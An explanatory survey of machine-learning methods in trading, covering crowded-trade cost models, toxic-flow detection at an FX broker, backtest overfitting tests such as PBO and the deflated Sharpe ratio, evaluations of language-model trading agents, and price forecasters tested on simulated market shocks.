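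In *Modelling Transaction Costs When Trades May Be Crowded*, Brière, Lehalle and colleagues (2020) try to infer the missing flow directly. They use a large set of trades by US institutions and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The variables include the stock's spread, turnover and volatility, the order's side and size, the net flow of all the institutions, and the cost. The network estimates the cost using the net flow if it is known. If it is missing, as it would be for a single firm during trading, the network uses the variables it can observe to estimate the probability of each possible net flow, then averages the cost over those possibilities. For example, a large sell order makes it more likely that other institutions are selling too.

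This worked better than ordinary regression, but the improvement was small in absolute terms. On new data, R², the share of the variation in costs that the model explained, rose from −0.17% for the smallest tenth of orders to 2.39% for the largest tenth. The negative value means the model did slightly worse than predicting the average cost every time. The model did better on large orders because they carry more information about what other institutions are doing. Forecast accuracy also depended heavily on the stock's volatility, which rises in a crisis.

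The network relies on the usual relation between a firm's order and everyone else's, the ratio in the equation above. If it learned in a calm market that others sell 0.5% for every 1% the firm sells, it would on average infer from a 5% sell order that others were selling 2.5%, even on a day when they were selling 20%. A live measure of other institutions' trading would correct this, but Brière and colleagues built the network for cases where such data arrive late or cover only some trades.

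## A foreign-exchange broker that predicts which client trades will lose it money

Many foreign-exchange brokers trade against their clients, unlike an execution agent, which trades on a client's behalf. When a client buys euros, the broker sells them at its own quoted price. The broker can then internalise the trade, keeping the position in the hope of closing it at a profit, or externalise it by buying the same amount of euros on an exchange. In *Detecting Toxic Flow*, Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023) trained a neural network on one broker's records to predict which trades would soon move against the broker. The network kept learning from new trades, so the study is useful for examining the common argument that a model can deal with distribution shift simply by continuing to update.

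### What informed clients cost

A simple formula gives the broker's expected profit on a trade that it keeps:

profit = s − πJ

Here s is the half-spread, the distance between the mid price and the broker's quote, π is the share of trades that come from informed clients, and J is the average price move against the broker after an informed trade. The formula assumes that the price does not move on average after the other trades. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives the same linear relation between the informed share and a market maker's break-even spread.

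In an invented example, the half-spread is 0.6 pips, where a pip is 0.0001 dollars per euro. J and the profit are also in pips.

| Market | π | J | Profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 5 | +0.1 |
| More informed trades | 0.3 | 5 | −0.9 |
| Larger price moves | 0.1 | 15 | −0.9 |
| Both | 0.3 | 15 | −3.9 |

Tripling either π or J costs the broker 1 pip per trade, but tripling both costs 4 pips, because the two are multiplied together. One trade in the last row loses as much as 39 calm trades earn. A half-spread of 4.5 pips would cover the loss, but such a wide quote would drive away some uninformed clients, so π would rise further.

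π and J may not be independent. In the simulations of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers tended to earn more as the market became better informed. Adverse selection cost them most when prices were far from fundamental value, because a small informed minority could then set off large reversals. A low share of informed trades is therefore not always safe.

### Why the client mix gets worse

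A broker can end up in the last row of the table by keeping its spread unchanged while its rivals widen theirs. Suppose five brokers each quote a half-spread of 0.6 pips and receive 90 uninformed and 10 informed trades an hour. The market becomes more volatile, and four of them widen to 3 pips. Clients who compare prices now prefer the fifth broker. Informed clients have more reason to compare, and some of their trades are worth making only at the narrower spread. For example, a trader who expects the price to move by 2 pips would refuse a quote 3 pips from the mid price but accept one 0.6 pips from it.

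If 32 of the rivals' 40 informed trades and 8 of their 360 uninformed trades move to the fifth broker, it has 140 trades an hour, of which 42, or 30%, are informed. If J also rises from 5 to 15, its hourly profit of 10 pips becomes a loss of 546 pips. The 40% rise in its volume could still look like commercial success.

Economists call this a winner's curse, because the dealer whose quote wins is often the one who has mispriced. *Win-score promotion gates in aggregator-routed RFQ markets* (2026) cites Roel Oomen's argument that the curse can get stronger as more dealers compete through an aggregator, a program that collects quotes from several dealers and picks the best. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), fear of the curse limits how much customers benefit from asking many dealers for a price.

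Some evidence suggests that a broker doesn't necessarily lose money by taking trades that others refuse. Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, simulated market makers that learned to quote against each other and against simple background quotes. In one version, the background quotes widened after losses and settled about 2.0 from the mid price instead of 0.67. The learning market makers then received more toxic flow, but the uninformed ones earned 86 to 97 per episode, compared with 39 to 45 without the widening. However, they had trained in that market and quoted wider spreads themselves, unlike a broker whose quotes stay the same. The simulation also assumed that the total toxicity of the flow was fixed, so J could not rise.

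Oberle and colleagues also tested a fixed quote, suited to a poorly informed rival, against a perfectly informed rival. It earned 24.2 units less than the learned policy. Widening the quote when the rival's behaviour gave a strong signal reduced the gap to 18.2, and tilting it in the direction implied by the rival's prices reduced the gap to 4.5. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (2025) similarly concludes that a market maker should not necessarily avoid informed clients, because the prices it shows them can help it learn where the market is going.

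### Six clients and 462,023 trades

Cartea and colleagues used records of euro-dollar trades from LMAX Broker and the related LMAX Exchange from 28 June to 21 October 2022. Six clients made 462,023 trades worth about 8.3 billion euros, and one of them made 68% of the trades. The median trade was 2,000 euros. Traders on the exchange do not know who is on the other side, but the broker knows which client sent each order.

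Researchers who study anonymous markets have to infer toxicity from the balance of buying and selling. One such measure, VPIN, compares buying with selling over blocks of equal volume. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether VPIN predicts anything beyond what trading intensity already does. Cartea and colleagues could instead label each trade, calling it toxic if the client could close it at a profit at some point within a chosen horizon. For example, a purchase at 1.0002 dollars is toxic over a ten-second horizon if the best bid on the exchange rises above 1.0002 in that time.

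By this definition, 6.6% of trades were toxic over one second, 38.2% over ten seconds, 58.4% over thirty and 71.0% over seventy. A toxic trade need not come from an informed client, because random price changes are often enough to make it profitable. Cartea and colleagues show this with a formula for a price that moves at random:

P(toxic) = 2 × [ 1 − Φ( S / (σ√G) ) ]

S is the full spread, σ the volatility, G the horizon in seconds and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is set so that the formula gives 38.2% at ten seconds, it gives 74% at seventy seconds, close to the data. At one second it gives 0.6%, about a tenth of the observed rate. Clients who trade just before quick price moves could explain this gap, but so could price jumps or a varying spread.

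The formula also suggests that if volatility doubles and the spread stays the same, the share of trades that are toxic over ten seconds rises from 38% to 66%, even if the clients are no better informed. If the spread doubles too, the share stays at 38%.

### How the network learns

The network receives 183 inputs for each trade. Of these, 168 describe recent activity through eight statistics, such as volatility and the average spread, each measured over seven intervals on three clocks, which count seconds, trades and volume. The other fifteen include the size of the order, the client's cash and inventory, and the share of the client's earlier trades that were toxic. Removing the client-specific inputs reduced the network's ability to predict the largest client's toxic trades by almost 20%. A single model for all six clients generally did better than a separate model for each, because it had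 more data.

Cartea and colleagues first trained all 38,700 parameters on data up to 29 July. From 1 August they used a method called PULSE, which adjusts only 120 numbers after each outcome. Of these, 100 are the weights of the last layer, and the other 20 move the earlier layers along directions that were important in the initial training. An update and a prediction together take less than a millisecond. For the last layer, the rule is

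new weights = old weights + Σ × h × (y − p)

where h is the output of the earlier layers and p the predicted probability that the trade is toxic. y is 1 if the trade turned out toxic and 0 if it did not. Σ is a matrix that measures how uncertain the model is about its weights. A surprising outcome therefore changes the weights more than an expected one, and changes them most where the model is least certain. Each outcome also reduces Σ.

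The study compared this network with a logistic regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a running average of past toxicity. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic trade higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Over a thirty-second horizon, the network with PULSE reached 62.5%, the random forest 56.8% and the logistic regression 50.0%. The running average did little better than guessing.

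The random forest performed best in early August and then got worse, while the network with PULSE remained steady. Weekly retraining slowed the random forest's decline, but the network still did better. These results suggest that the relation between inputs and toxicity changed somewhat within three months, and that frequent updating helped. The comparison does not isolate the effect of updating, because the network and the random forest are also different kinds of model.

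In a trading simulation, the broker kept trades whose predicted probability of being toxic was below a cutoff and externalised the rest. PULSE produced the highest profit at every horizon. For each method, though, Cartea and colleagues reported the cutoff that turned out to earn the most, which a real broker could not have known in advance. On a 2,000-euro trade, the median loss was only about 14 cents if the trade was toxic, and the median profit was about 16 cents if it was not.

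### Does continuous updating solve the problem?

Updating has the advantage that the broker learns the outcome of every client trade, including those it passes on, because the label depends only on later prices on the exchange. But with a thirty-second horizon, the broker has to wait thirty seconds for each outcome. The median gap between trades was 1.8 seconds, and at that pace about 17 trades arrive before the first outcome is known. If each loses 3.9 pips, as in the last row of the table, the broker loses 66 pips in that time.

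The broker also needs more than a few outcomes to estimate the toxicity rate. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of trades. With a rate of 38%, it is 11 percentage points after 20 trades and 5 after 100. If the broker waits for 100 outcomes before it stops keeping the bad trades, then with the delay it keeps about 117 of them and loses 456 pips. That equals the profit on about 4,560 calm trades, which is most of a day's business at LMAX's average of about 5,500 trades a day. But at one trade every 1.8 seconds, the episode lasts only three and a half minutes. A broker that learned that fast would probably survive a change in its client mix.

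Whether PULSE would learn this quickly is unclear. It treats the true parameters as constant, so it gives old trades as much weight as new ones. In the simplest case, a model with one constant input, its rule is roughly a running average:

new estimate = old estimate + (y − old estimate)/n

By the end of August, such an average would contain about 126,000 trades. If the toxicity rate then jumped to a new level, the estimate would need another 126,000 trades, or 23 trading days, to move halfway there. The full network can react faster when a crisis produces unfamiliar inputs, because Σ is still large for those. But if familiar inputs start to predict different outcomes (concept shift), the new trades have to outweigh everything the network learned before. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, warn that plain Bayesian updating adapts slowly in changing environments and can become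 confident in the wrong answer.

The usual remedy is to discard old data, which adds noise. *Can Deep Learning Predict Risky Retail Investors?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a large British retail trading firm that judged clients on only their previous 20 trades, hedging the trades of any client who had earned more than 5% over them. A single trade could change a client's status, so the firm often left one trade unhedged and hedged a later one from the same client. Yang and colleagues point out that even a poor trader occasionally makes a profit, so past returns are not necessarily a reliable sign of skill. Discarding old data also removes the record of earlier crises. Nassar and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the learner select which past observations to use.

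Two of the three researchers behind PULSE have since worked on this problem. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2024) describes a family of methods that model change explicitly, for example by estimating the time since the last abrupt break. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) notes that most existing methods assume either abrupt breaks or gradual drift, and proposes one that allows for both. A liquidity crisis may well involve both, if rivals withdraw suddenly and clients change their behaviour over several days.

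Even a perfect forecast of toxicity would leave out J. If the broker ignores its inventory risk, the rule in *Detecting Toxic Flow* is to keep a trade when p < s/J, which is the profit formula applied to a single trade. With s = 0.6, the cutoff falls from 12% to 4% when J rises from 5 to 15. A trade with a 10% chance of being toxic then goes from an expected profit of 0.1 to an expected loss of 0.9, although the 10% forecast is still correct. PULSE cannot learn this from its labels, which record whether the price moved past the client's entry price but not how far. The broker would have to update the cutoff as well. *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (2025) describes a way to train the whole strategy for keeping or passing on trades directly on data, without first calibrating a market model's parameters, but this data would also have to include large price moves.

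The LMAX sample is a poor test of how the model would perform in a liquidity crisis. It includes late September 2022, when UK government bonds were in crisis and sterling fell sharply, but Cartea and colleagues do not analyse those days separately. The euro-dollar market is also among the most liquid in the world. PULSE's steady AUC over the period is mildly reassuring, but AUC only measures how well a model ranks trades. If every trade became more toxic and the ranking stayed the same, the broker would lose money with no change in AUC. There is also little evidence from elsewhere on how clients change in a crisis. *When the Rules Change* (2026) points out that most studies of informed trading estimate one average effect for each type of trader, so they do not show how that effect varies between regimes.

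Identifying toxic trades helps only if the broker can pass them on cheaply. The simulation assumes that the broker always quotes the best prices on the exchange and that passing a trade on does not move the market. The broker's quotes therefore widen whenever the exchange's do, so the simulation does not cover a broker that fails to react. If such a broker still quotes a half-spread of 0.6 pips when the exchange's has risen to 3, it loses 2.4 pips on every trade it passes on immediately. The loss would be larger if many brokers did the same. In the model of *Competition in Dealer Markets with Internalisation and Externalisation* (2026), hedging costs rise much more sharply when dealers ignore the price impact of each other's trades.

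Matching one client's sale with another's purchase avoids the exchange. But *FX Market Making with Internal Liquidity* (2025) notes that such matches tend to be scarce, and they would be scarcer if most clients wanted to sell. A broker that keeps the trades instead will soon reach its limits. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) tested a market-making agent that had trained on balanced order flow. When the share of buy orders switched among levels ranging from 20% to 80%, the agent repeatedly hit its inventory limit of eight units.

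## 888 Quantopian strategies: how backtests overfit the past

Choosing the most profitable cutoff after the fact, as Cartea and colleagues did, makes past results look better than future ones are likely to be. Strategy developers routinely make such choices. They run a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on historical data, then change something and run it again. They mostly compare versions by their Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 5 percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

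### Backtests compared with later results

Quantopian ran a website where the public could write and backtest trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 of these strategies. Each strategy had at least six months of out-of-sample results, which come from data not used to develop it. All four researchers worked for Quantopian, which had an interest in finding the good strategies among its users' work.

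The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in out-of-sample performance, equivalent to a correlation below 0.16. Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and whether the strategy hedged its positions predicted it better. This may be because users chose their strategies for high returns, so repeated backtesting inflated the returns more than it distorted the measures of risk. Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on many features of the backtests, and these models explained 17% of the variation among strategies held out of training. But those strategies probably traded in much the same months as the training strategies, so the models may have partly learned which kinds of strategy suited the market in those months.

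A weak correlation does not prove overfitting, because six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√y, where y is the number of years, so it is 1.4 for half a year. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of the strategies have a variance of 0.41. Measured over six months, they have a variance of 0.41 + 2, and even someone who knew all the true values could explain only 0.41/2.41, or 17%, of it. An honest five-year backtest has an error variance of 0.2 and would explain

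0.41² / (0.61 × 2.41) = 11%

On these assumptions, noise explains most of the correlation's weakness, but not the gap between 11% and less than 2.5%. The calculation treats each strategy's luck as independent, although many of the strategies must have risen and fallen with the same market.

The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest, as we would expect if users were fitting their strategies to noise. This is more direct evidence of overfitting. Users with poor ideas may also have needed more attempts to get a good result, but even then the backtest they finally accepted was misleading.

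Professionals have the same problem. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted. Performance fell by a median of 73% once the strategies went live, which would reduce a backtest Sharpe ratio of 1.2 to about 0.3.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Luck alone can produce an impressive backtest if a researcher tries enough strategies. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013) calculate how impressive the best of N independent strategies will look on average when all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over a backtest of y years, each strategy's measured annualized Sharpe ratio is approximately normal, with a mean of zero and a standard error of 1/√y.

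The expected number of strategies that score above a level x is N(1 − Φ(x)), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This number is 1 at the level

a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

so the best score is usually somewhere near a. For large N, the probability that all N scores lie below x is

Φ(x)^N ≈ exp(−N(1 − Φ(x)))

Extreme value theory gives an approximation for the same probability, the Gumbel distribution, exp(−exp(−(x − a)/b)), where b measures the spread of the best score. The two expressions agree at x = a + b if N(1 − Φ(a + b)) = 1/e, which means that

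a + b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

The mean of a Gumbel distribution is a + γb, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Substituting for a and b gives

E[best] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

For N = 100, the two inverse values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the expected best score is 2.53 standard errors. Dividing by √y turns it into an annual Sharpe ratio:

| Worthless strategies tried | One year of data | Five years | Twenty years |
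|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

More data helps much more than fewer trials. Going from 1,000 strategies to 100 lowers the five-year figure by less than a quarter, while going from five years to twenty halves it. Bailey and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the shortest backtest that keeps the expected best score no higher than 1. A researcher can run only 7 trials with two years of data, and 45 with five years. It is possible to exceed these limits almost without noticing, since a strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions.

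Most versions of a strategy are similar, so the number of independent trials is smaller than the number of backtests. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which the rule closed the position, and whether it bought or sold, which made 8,800 combinations. The best one had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. The formula gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials over four years. A best of 1.27 corresponds to roughly 100 independent trials.

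The formula also applies to execution agents, with the average cost per order in place of the Sharpe ratio. If the cost per order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points and a bank tests each version of an agent on a separate set of 400 orders, the standard error of each average is 2.5 basis points. The best of 100 equally good versions will then appear, on average, 6.3 basis points cheaper than it is. Testing every version on the same orders would reduce this bias, because an unusually cheap or expensive order would tend to affect all the versions similarly. A bank that trained one design 100 times with different random seeds, as Ardaiz and colleagues did in their training runs, and used the best result would also be choosing among 100 trials.

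Bailey and colleagues also conclude that a good backtest can be a sign of future losses, not just disappointing returns, when nobody has controlled for overfitting. They studied series of returns that tend to go back to a normal level after a good or bad spell. If a strategy did well in its backtest because of a good spell, choosing it means buying into the decline that follows. The near-zero correlation at Quantopian gives this stronger claim little support, though it may hold for particular strategies, such as ones that other investors have since copied.

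### Walk-forward testing and purged cross-validation

The simplest protection against overfitting is to hold back some data for a final test. Walk-forward testing does this repeatedly. A developer trains a model on 2015 to 2017 and tests it on 2018, then trains on 2016 to 2018 and tests on 2019, and so on. As in real use, the model trains only on data from before the period it is tested on. The test can detect a model that has merely memorised its training years, or one whose performance fades as the market changes. It is also the most natural way to use a crisis in the historical data, because the model is tested on the first crisis before it has trained on it.

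But the developer usually knows about the crisis. The Economist (2015) gives the example of a researcher who avoids bank shares in 2007 and 2008. If the developer tries 100 models and keeps the one with the best walk-forward results, the calculation in the table applies to those results too.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of limited data. It divides the record into, say, ten blocks and tests the model on each block after training it on the other nine. In finance, this can leak information from the test block into training because outcomes take time to appear. In the LMAX data, a trade at noon might be labeled toxic or harmless based on prices up to thirty seconds later. If the test block starts ten seconds after noon, that training label uses prices from the test period.

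Purged cross-validation removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps with the test block. Many versions also leave a gap after the block, called an embargo, because prices there are still closely related to those in the test. A model that does much worse after purging was probably benefiting from information leaked between the training and test data. Purging does not correct for the number of models tried. It also allows training on later data, so a model tested on March 2020 may have been trained on data from April 2020, which makes the test easier than the real event.

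### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the act of choosing. They ask how often the version that was best on one half of the data turns out to be worse than the median version on the other half. Suppose a researcher has tried 100 versions of a strategy and has kept the daily profits of each for four years. The procedure has four steps:

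1. Divide the four years into 16 blocks of three months.
2. Choose eight blocks as the training half and use the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each of these splits, find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio in the training half, and rank it against the others in the test half, with 1 as the worst and 100 as the best.
4. Convert the rank into ω = rank/101 and λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, is the share of splits in which λ is negative.

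A version that ranks 30th has an ω of 0.30 and a λ of −0.86, so that split counts towards the PBO. If choosing the best version is no better than picking one at random, the PBO should be around 50%.

Bailey and colleagues applied the method to the monthly trading rule from the random prices and got a PBO of 55%. They then made a second series with a real monthly effect by raising the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than the 1.27 from random prices, but the PBO fell to 13%. The method can thus distinguish between backtests with similar Sharpe ratios. However, the paper describes 5% as the customary limit, so a researcher using that limit would have rejected the real effect too.

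The method needs a complete record of every version the researcher tried. If the record omits the failures, the winner's rank among the remaining versions is misleading. The PBO can also be high when all the versions are equally good, because which one ranks first is then a matter of chance. For learned agents, Bailey and colleagues recommend counting only the final result of each guided search. A training run therefore counts as one trial, even if the program tried millions of small adjustments to its network. Researchers need separate data to detect overfitting within a run.

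### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, give a correction that does not require the daily profits of every version. It compares the measured Sharpe ratio with the one that luck would have produced and returns a probability:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

SR is the daily Sharpe ratio and T is the number of days. SR₀ is the expected best score given above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more frequent.

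*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives the example of a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The strategy is the best of 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. Luck alone would then produce an annual Sharpe ratio (SR₀) of √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the strategy has a DSR of 90%, so it fails a test at the usual 95% level. If the researcher claimed to have tried only this strategy, SR₀ would be zero and the DSR would be almost 100%. Harvey (2013) proposes a similar "haircut" for reported Sharpe ratios and a minimum profit that a strategy must earn to count as significant.

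The deflated Sharpe ratio uses skewness and kurtosis calculated from the same record as the returns, so it reflects a crisis only if the record includes one. Adding one day with a loss of 15 standard deviations to 1,250 days of normally distributed returns would change the skewness from zero to about −2 and the kurtosis from 3 to about 31, but the ratio would not reflect that loss if it came just after the data ended.

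### A crisis that is not in the data

None of these methods can show how an agent will perform in a regime missing from its data. Suppose two markets have identical histories up to today, but in the next crisis a strategy will lose 5% in one and 60% in the other. Walk-forward results, purged cross-validation, the PBO and the deflated Sharpe ratio are all calculated from that history, so they would be the same in both markets. More computing power or a better formula would not change this. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for the PBO, which accounts for a structural break only if it occurs within the dataset.

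If an agent has a low PBO and then fails in a crisis, overfitting to calm data is a less likely cause, and concept shift or the agent's own market impact is a more likely one. But a low PBO from five calm years could falsely reassure a bank, because the version of an agent that profits most in calm years may be the one that relies most on other traders to keep quoting.

### What stress scenarios and synthetic data add

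A bank can learn something about how its agent would behave in unseen conditions by testing it on simulated ones. For example, the developer of the agent with 100,000 shares to sell can show it an order book with nine tenths of the depth missing and check whether it still sends 8,300 shares every five minutes. Unlike this check, estimating the loss requires a theory of how the market would react, because the loss depends on how fast new bids arrive and whether other sellers speed up.

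Developers can take a scenario from an old crisis, perhaps in another market. The prices and spreads are real, but they reflect how the market responded to traders at the time, and the next crisis may differ in the details that matter to the agent. Developers can also invent a scenario, for example by tripling the spread, but this can create an impossible combination of inputs. If the spread triples while volatility and trading volume stay at their calm levels, the agent may act more foolishly or more sensibly than it would in a real market.

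Synthetic data come from a model of the market that can generate as many price histories as a developer wants, so a strategy can be tested on a range of outcomes instead of the single historical path. Researchers can also make controlled comparisons, for example by subjecting price forecasters to a simulated market shock. But Bailey and colleagues warn that the model generating the data may itself be overfit or may leave out important features of the market. A generator trained on five calm years can produce 10,000 more calm years, which reduces the random error in the simulation but does not add a crisis. To simulate a crisis, developers have to change the generator's parameters, and the size of the change is an assumption. Firms still have to make such assumptions where regulators require stress tests, as the European Union does for some trading algorithms.

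Scenarios are therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that an agent is safe. An agent that sells at full speed into a nearly empty order book has a fault, whatever the next crisis looks like. If it slows down instead, it has passed only that one test, and slowing down may only postpone the loss when the order has to be finished within the hour.

### Reinforcement-learning and language-model traders

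Much of the recent research on trading agents uses large language models, which read news and company reports along with prices and decide whether to buy, hold or sell. Many published tests are tiny. Two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, were originally evaluated on five stocks and six assets respectively, each over six months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a larger test named FINSABER. It covers 2004 to 2024 in rolling windows and draws its stocks from the S&P 500 as the index stood at the start of each window, including companies that later disappeared from the market. Choosing only well-known companies, such as Tesla and Amazon, favours any strategy that buys, because these companies are already known to have done well.

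They first repeated an earlier test on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio was 2.68, but in the new runs it was 0.93 with the language model GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with the larger GPT-4o. Even the published figure was less than two standard errors above zero, since the standard error for half a year is 1.4. Over the longer period, FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 0.64, compared with 0.63 from buying and holding the shares.

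The wider test was less favourable. For stocks chosen at random, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Four standard reinforcement-learning methods scored between 0.09 and 0.18, and ARIMA, an older statistical forecasting method, scored 0.26. The reinforcement-learning methods did limit losses, with average maximum drawdowns between 9% and 18%, compared with 35% for buying and holding, but they gave up so much return that the trade-off was poor.

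Li and colleagues then divided the years by the return of the S&P 500. They called a year a bull year if the index rose by at least 20% and a bear year if it fell by at least 20%. The average Sharpe ratios were:

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the language-model agents are too cautious when the market rises and too aggressive when it falls. The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker, because only 2008 seems to meet their definition of a bear year. The index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022, so the right-hand column probably describes a single crisis. Classifying the market by calendar year can also hide a liquidity crisis that lasts a few weeks. 2020 was neither a bull nor a bear year, as the index recovered from the March crash and ended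 higher.

FINSABER tests investment decisions, not execution. It charges a retail broker's commission of about half a cent a share, which leaves out the cost of selling a large holding when buyers have withdrawn. The language models it tested are old by now, and newer ones may well trade better. The results still illustrate how much a conclusion can depend on six months and a handful of stocks.

### Models that already know the crisis

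Newer language models are harder to test on past data because their training text describes what happened. A model trained on text from 2021 has learned that shares crashed in March 2020 and then recovered. If it sells in the February 2020 portion of a backtest, it may be predicting the crash or recalling it. Purging the trading data does not help, because the information is in the model's training text. A clean test of February 2020 would need a model whose training text ended before that month.

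Li and colleagues could not rule out such leakage in their test. They argue that it does not undermine their conclusion, because it would have favoured the language models, which still lost to simple methods. That argument would not help a study in which the language models did well. If a current model avoided the losses of 2008 in a backtest, nobody could tell how much of its success came from skill. A firm's private order flow is less likely to be in a model's training text, but the prices and news from the same period are public.

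The alternative is to test the models in live markets. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading language models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four rounds with different rules, and each model received $10,000 per round. According to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026), the models lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

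These results are weak evidence about the models' ability. Over ten trading days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 5, and the best of 32 independent traders with no skill would be expected to score around 10. The 32 results were not independent, because the models traded similar shares and one of the rounds encouraged high leverage. Bloomberg also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted 11 trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Luck would produce a profitable winner among several contestants, so the median is more informative. It may reflect trading costs and the contests' rules as much as the models. A two-week contest will also rarely coincide with a liquidity crisis.

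## Price forecasters tested on a simulated market shock

Researchers can simulate a crisis instead of waiting for one to occur during a live contest. In 2022, Cao and colleagues at the University of Southern California and JPMorgan AI Research used a simulator to test models that forecast the mid price from the limit order book. They trained the models on calm days and tested them after a sudden shock. The model that did best in calm conditions did worst after a large shock.

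### How ABIDES produces a shock

The data, named DSLOB, come from ABIDES, a program that simulates an exchange similar to Nasdaq and the traders who use it. Prices result from the orders of 161 artificial traders of four kinds:

- Fifty noise agents place limit orders of random size, to buy or sell at random.
- A hundred value agents estimate what the share is really worth from imperfect information. They buy if they expect the price to rise and sell if they expect it to fall.
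- Ten momentum agents compare the average price over a short recent period with the average over a longer one, and buy when the short average is higher.
- One market maker posts orders to buy and to sell at several prices every five seconds.

The true value of the share stays close to 100,000. To create a shock, Cao and colleagues change the value that the value agents observe, one to two hours after the market opens. The change is equally likely to be up or down, and averages 200 for a small shock and 400 for a large one. The value agents also start arriving more often, at the rate

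λ(t) = λ₀ × (1 + A × exp(−θ(t − T)))

where λ₀ is the calm rate, T is the time of the shock and θ sets how fast the extra activity fades. A is 2 for a small shock and 3 for a large one, so arrivals immediately triple or quadruple and then fall back to normal.

These shocks are only 0.2% and 0.4% of the share's value. A real share with a daily volatility of 2% moves by more than that on most days, but the simulated calm days are much calmer. With the settings in the paper's appendix, the true value has a long-run standard deviation of only about 0.7, so even the small shock is almost 300 times as large. The market price varies more than the true value because the agents' information is noisy, but the training data still contain nothing like these shocks.

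The market maker keeps posting orders every five seconds, whereas many market makers would withdraw in a liquidity crisis. The simulation is therefore closer to a day with important news than to a liquidity crisis.

### The best model became the worst

Cao and colleagues simulated 365 trading days, half of them without a shock. Each model received the 100 most recent states of the order book, with the price and size at ten levels on each side.

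They compared three neural networks. AdaRNN is meant for data whose distribution changes, and is trained to find features that stay similar across periods of its training data. The Transformer is a general design for sequences. Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) designed the third network, DeepLOB, specifically for order books. It combines the price and size at each level, then combines the levels, and uses a memory component to follow changes over time.

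The table gives each model's root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Model | No shock | After a small shock | After a large shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB | 0.66 | 1.08 | 2.25 |
| Transformer | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| AdaRNN | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

DeepLOB's error more than tripled after a large shock. After a small shock, DeepLOB was only slightly worse than the other two models, and the difference was about the same size as the ±0.07 margin that Cao and colleagues report for it. The reversal is therefore clear only for the large shock, and the evidence comes from three models in one simulated market.

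### AdaRNN's constant error

AdaRNN's error hardly changed, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that methods designed for distribution shift are more robust. But its error was close to 1, which could also mean the model had learned nothing useful. Researchers often rescale data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If they do this separately for each test set, a model that always predicts the average has an RMSE of exactly 1.

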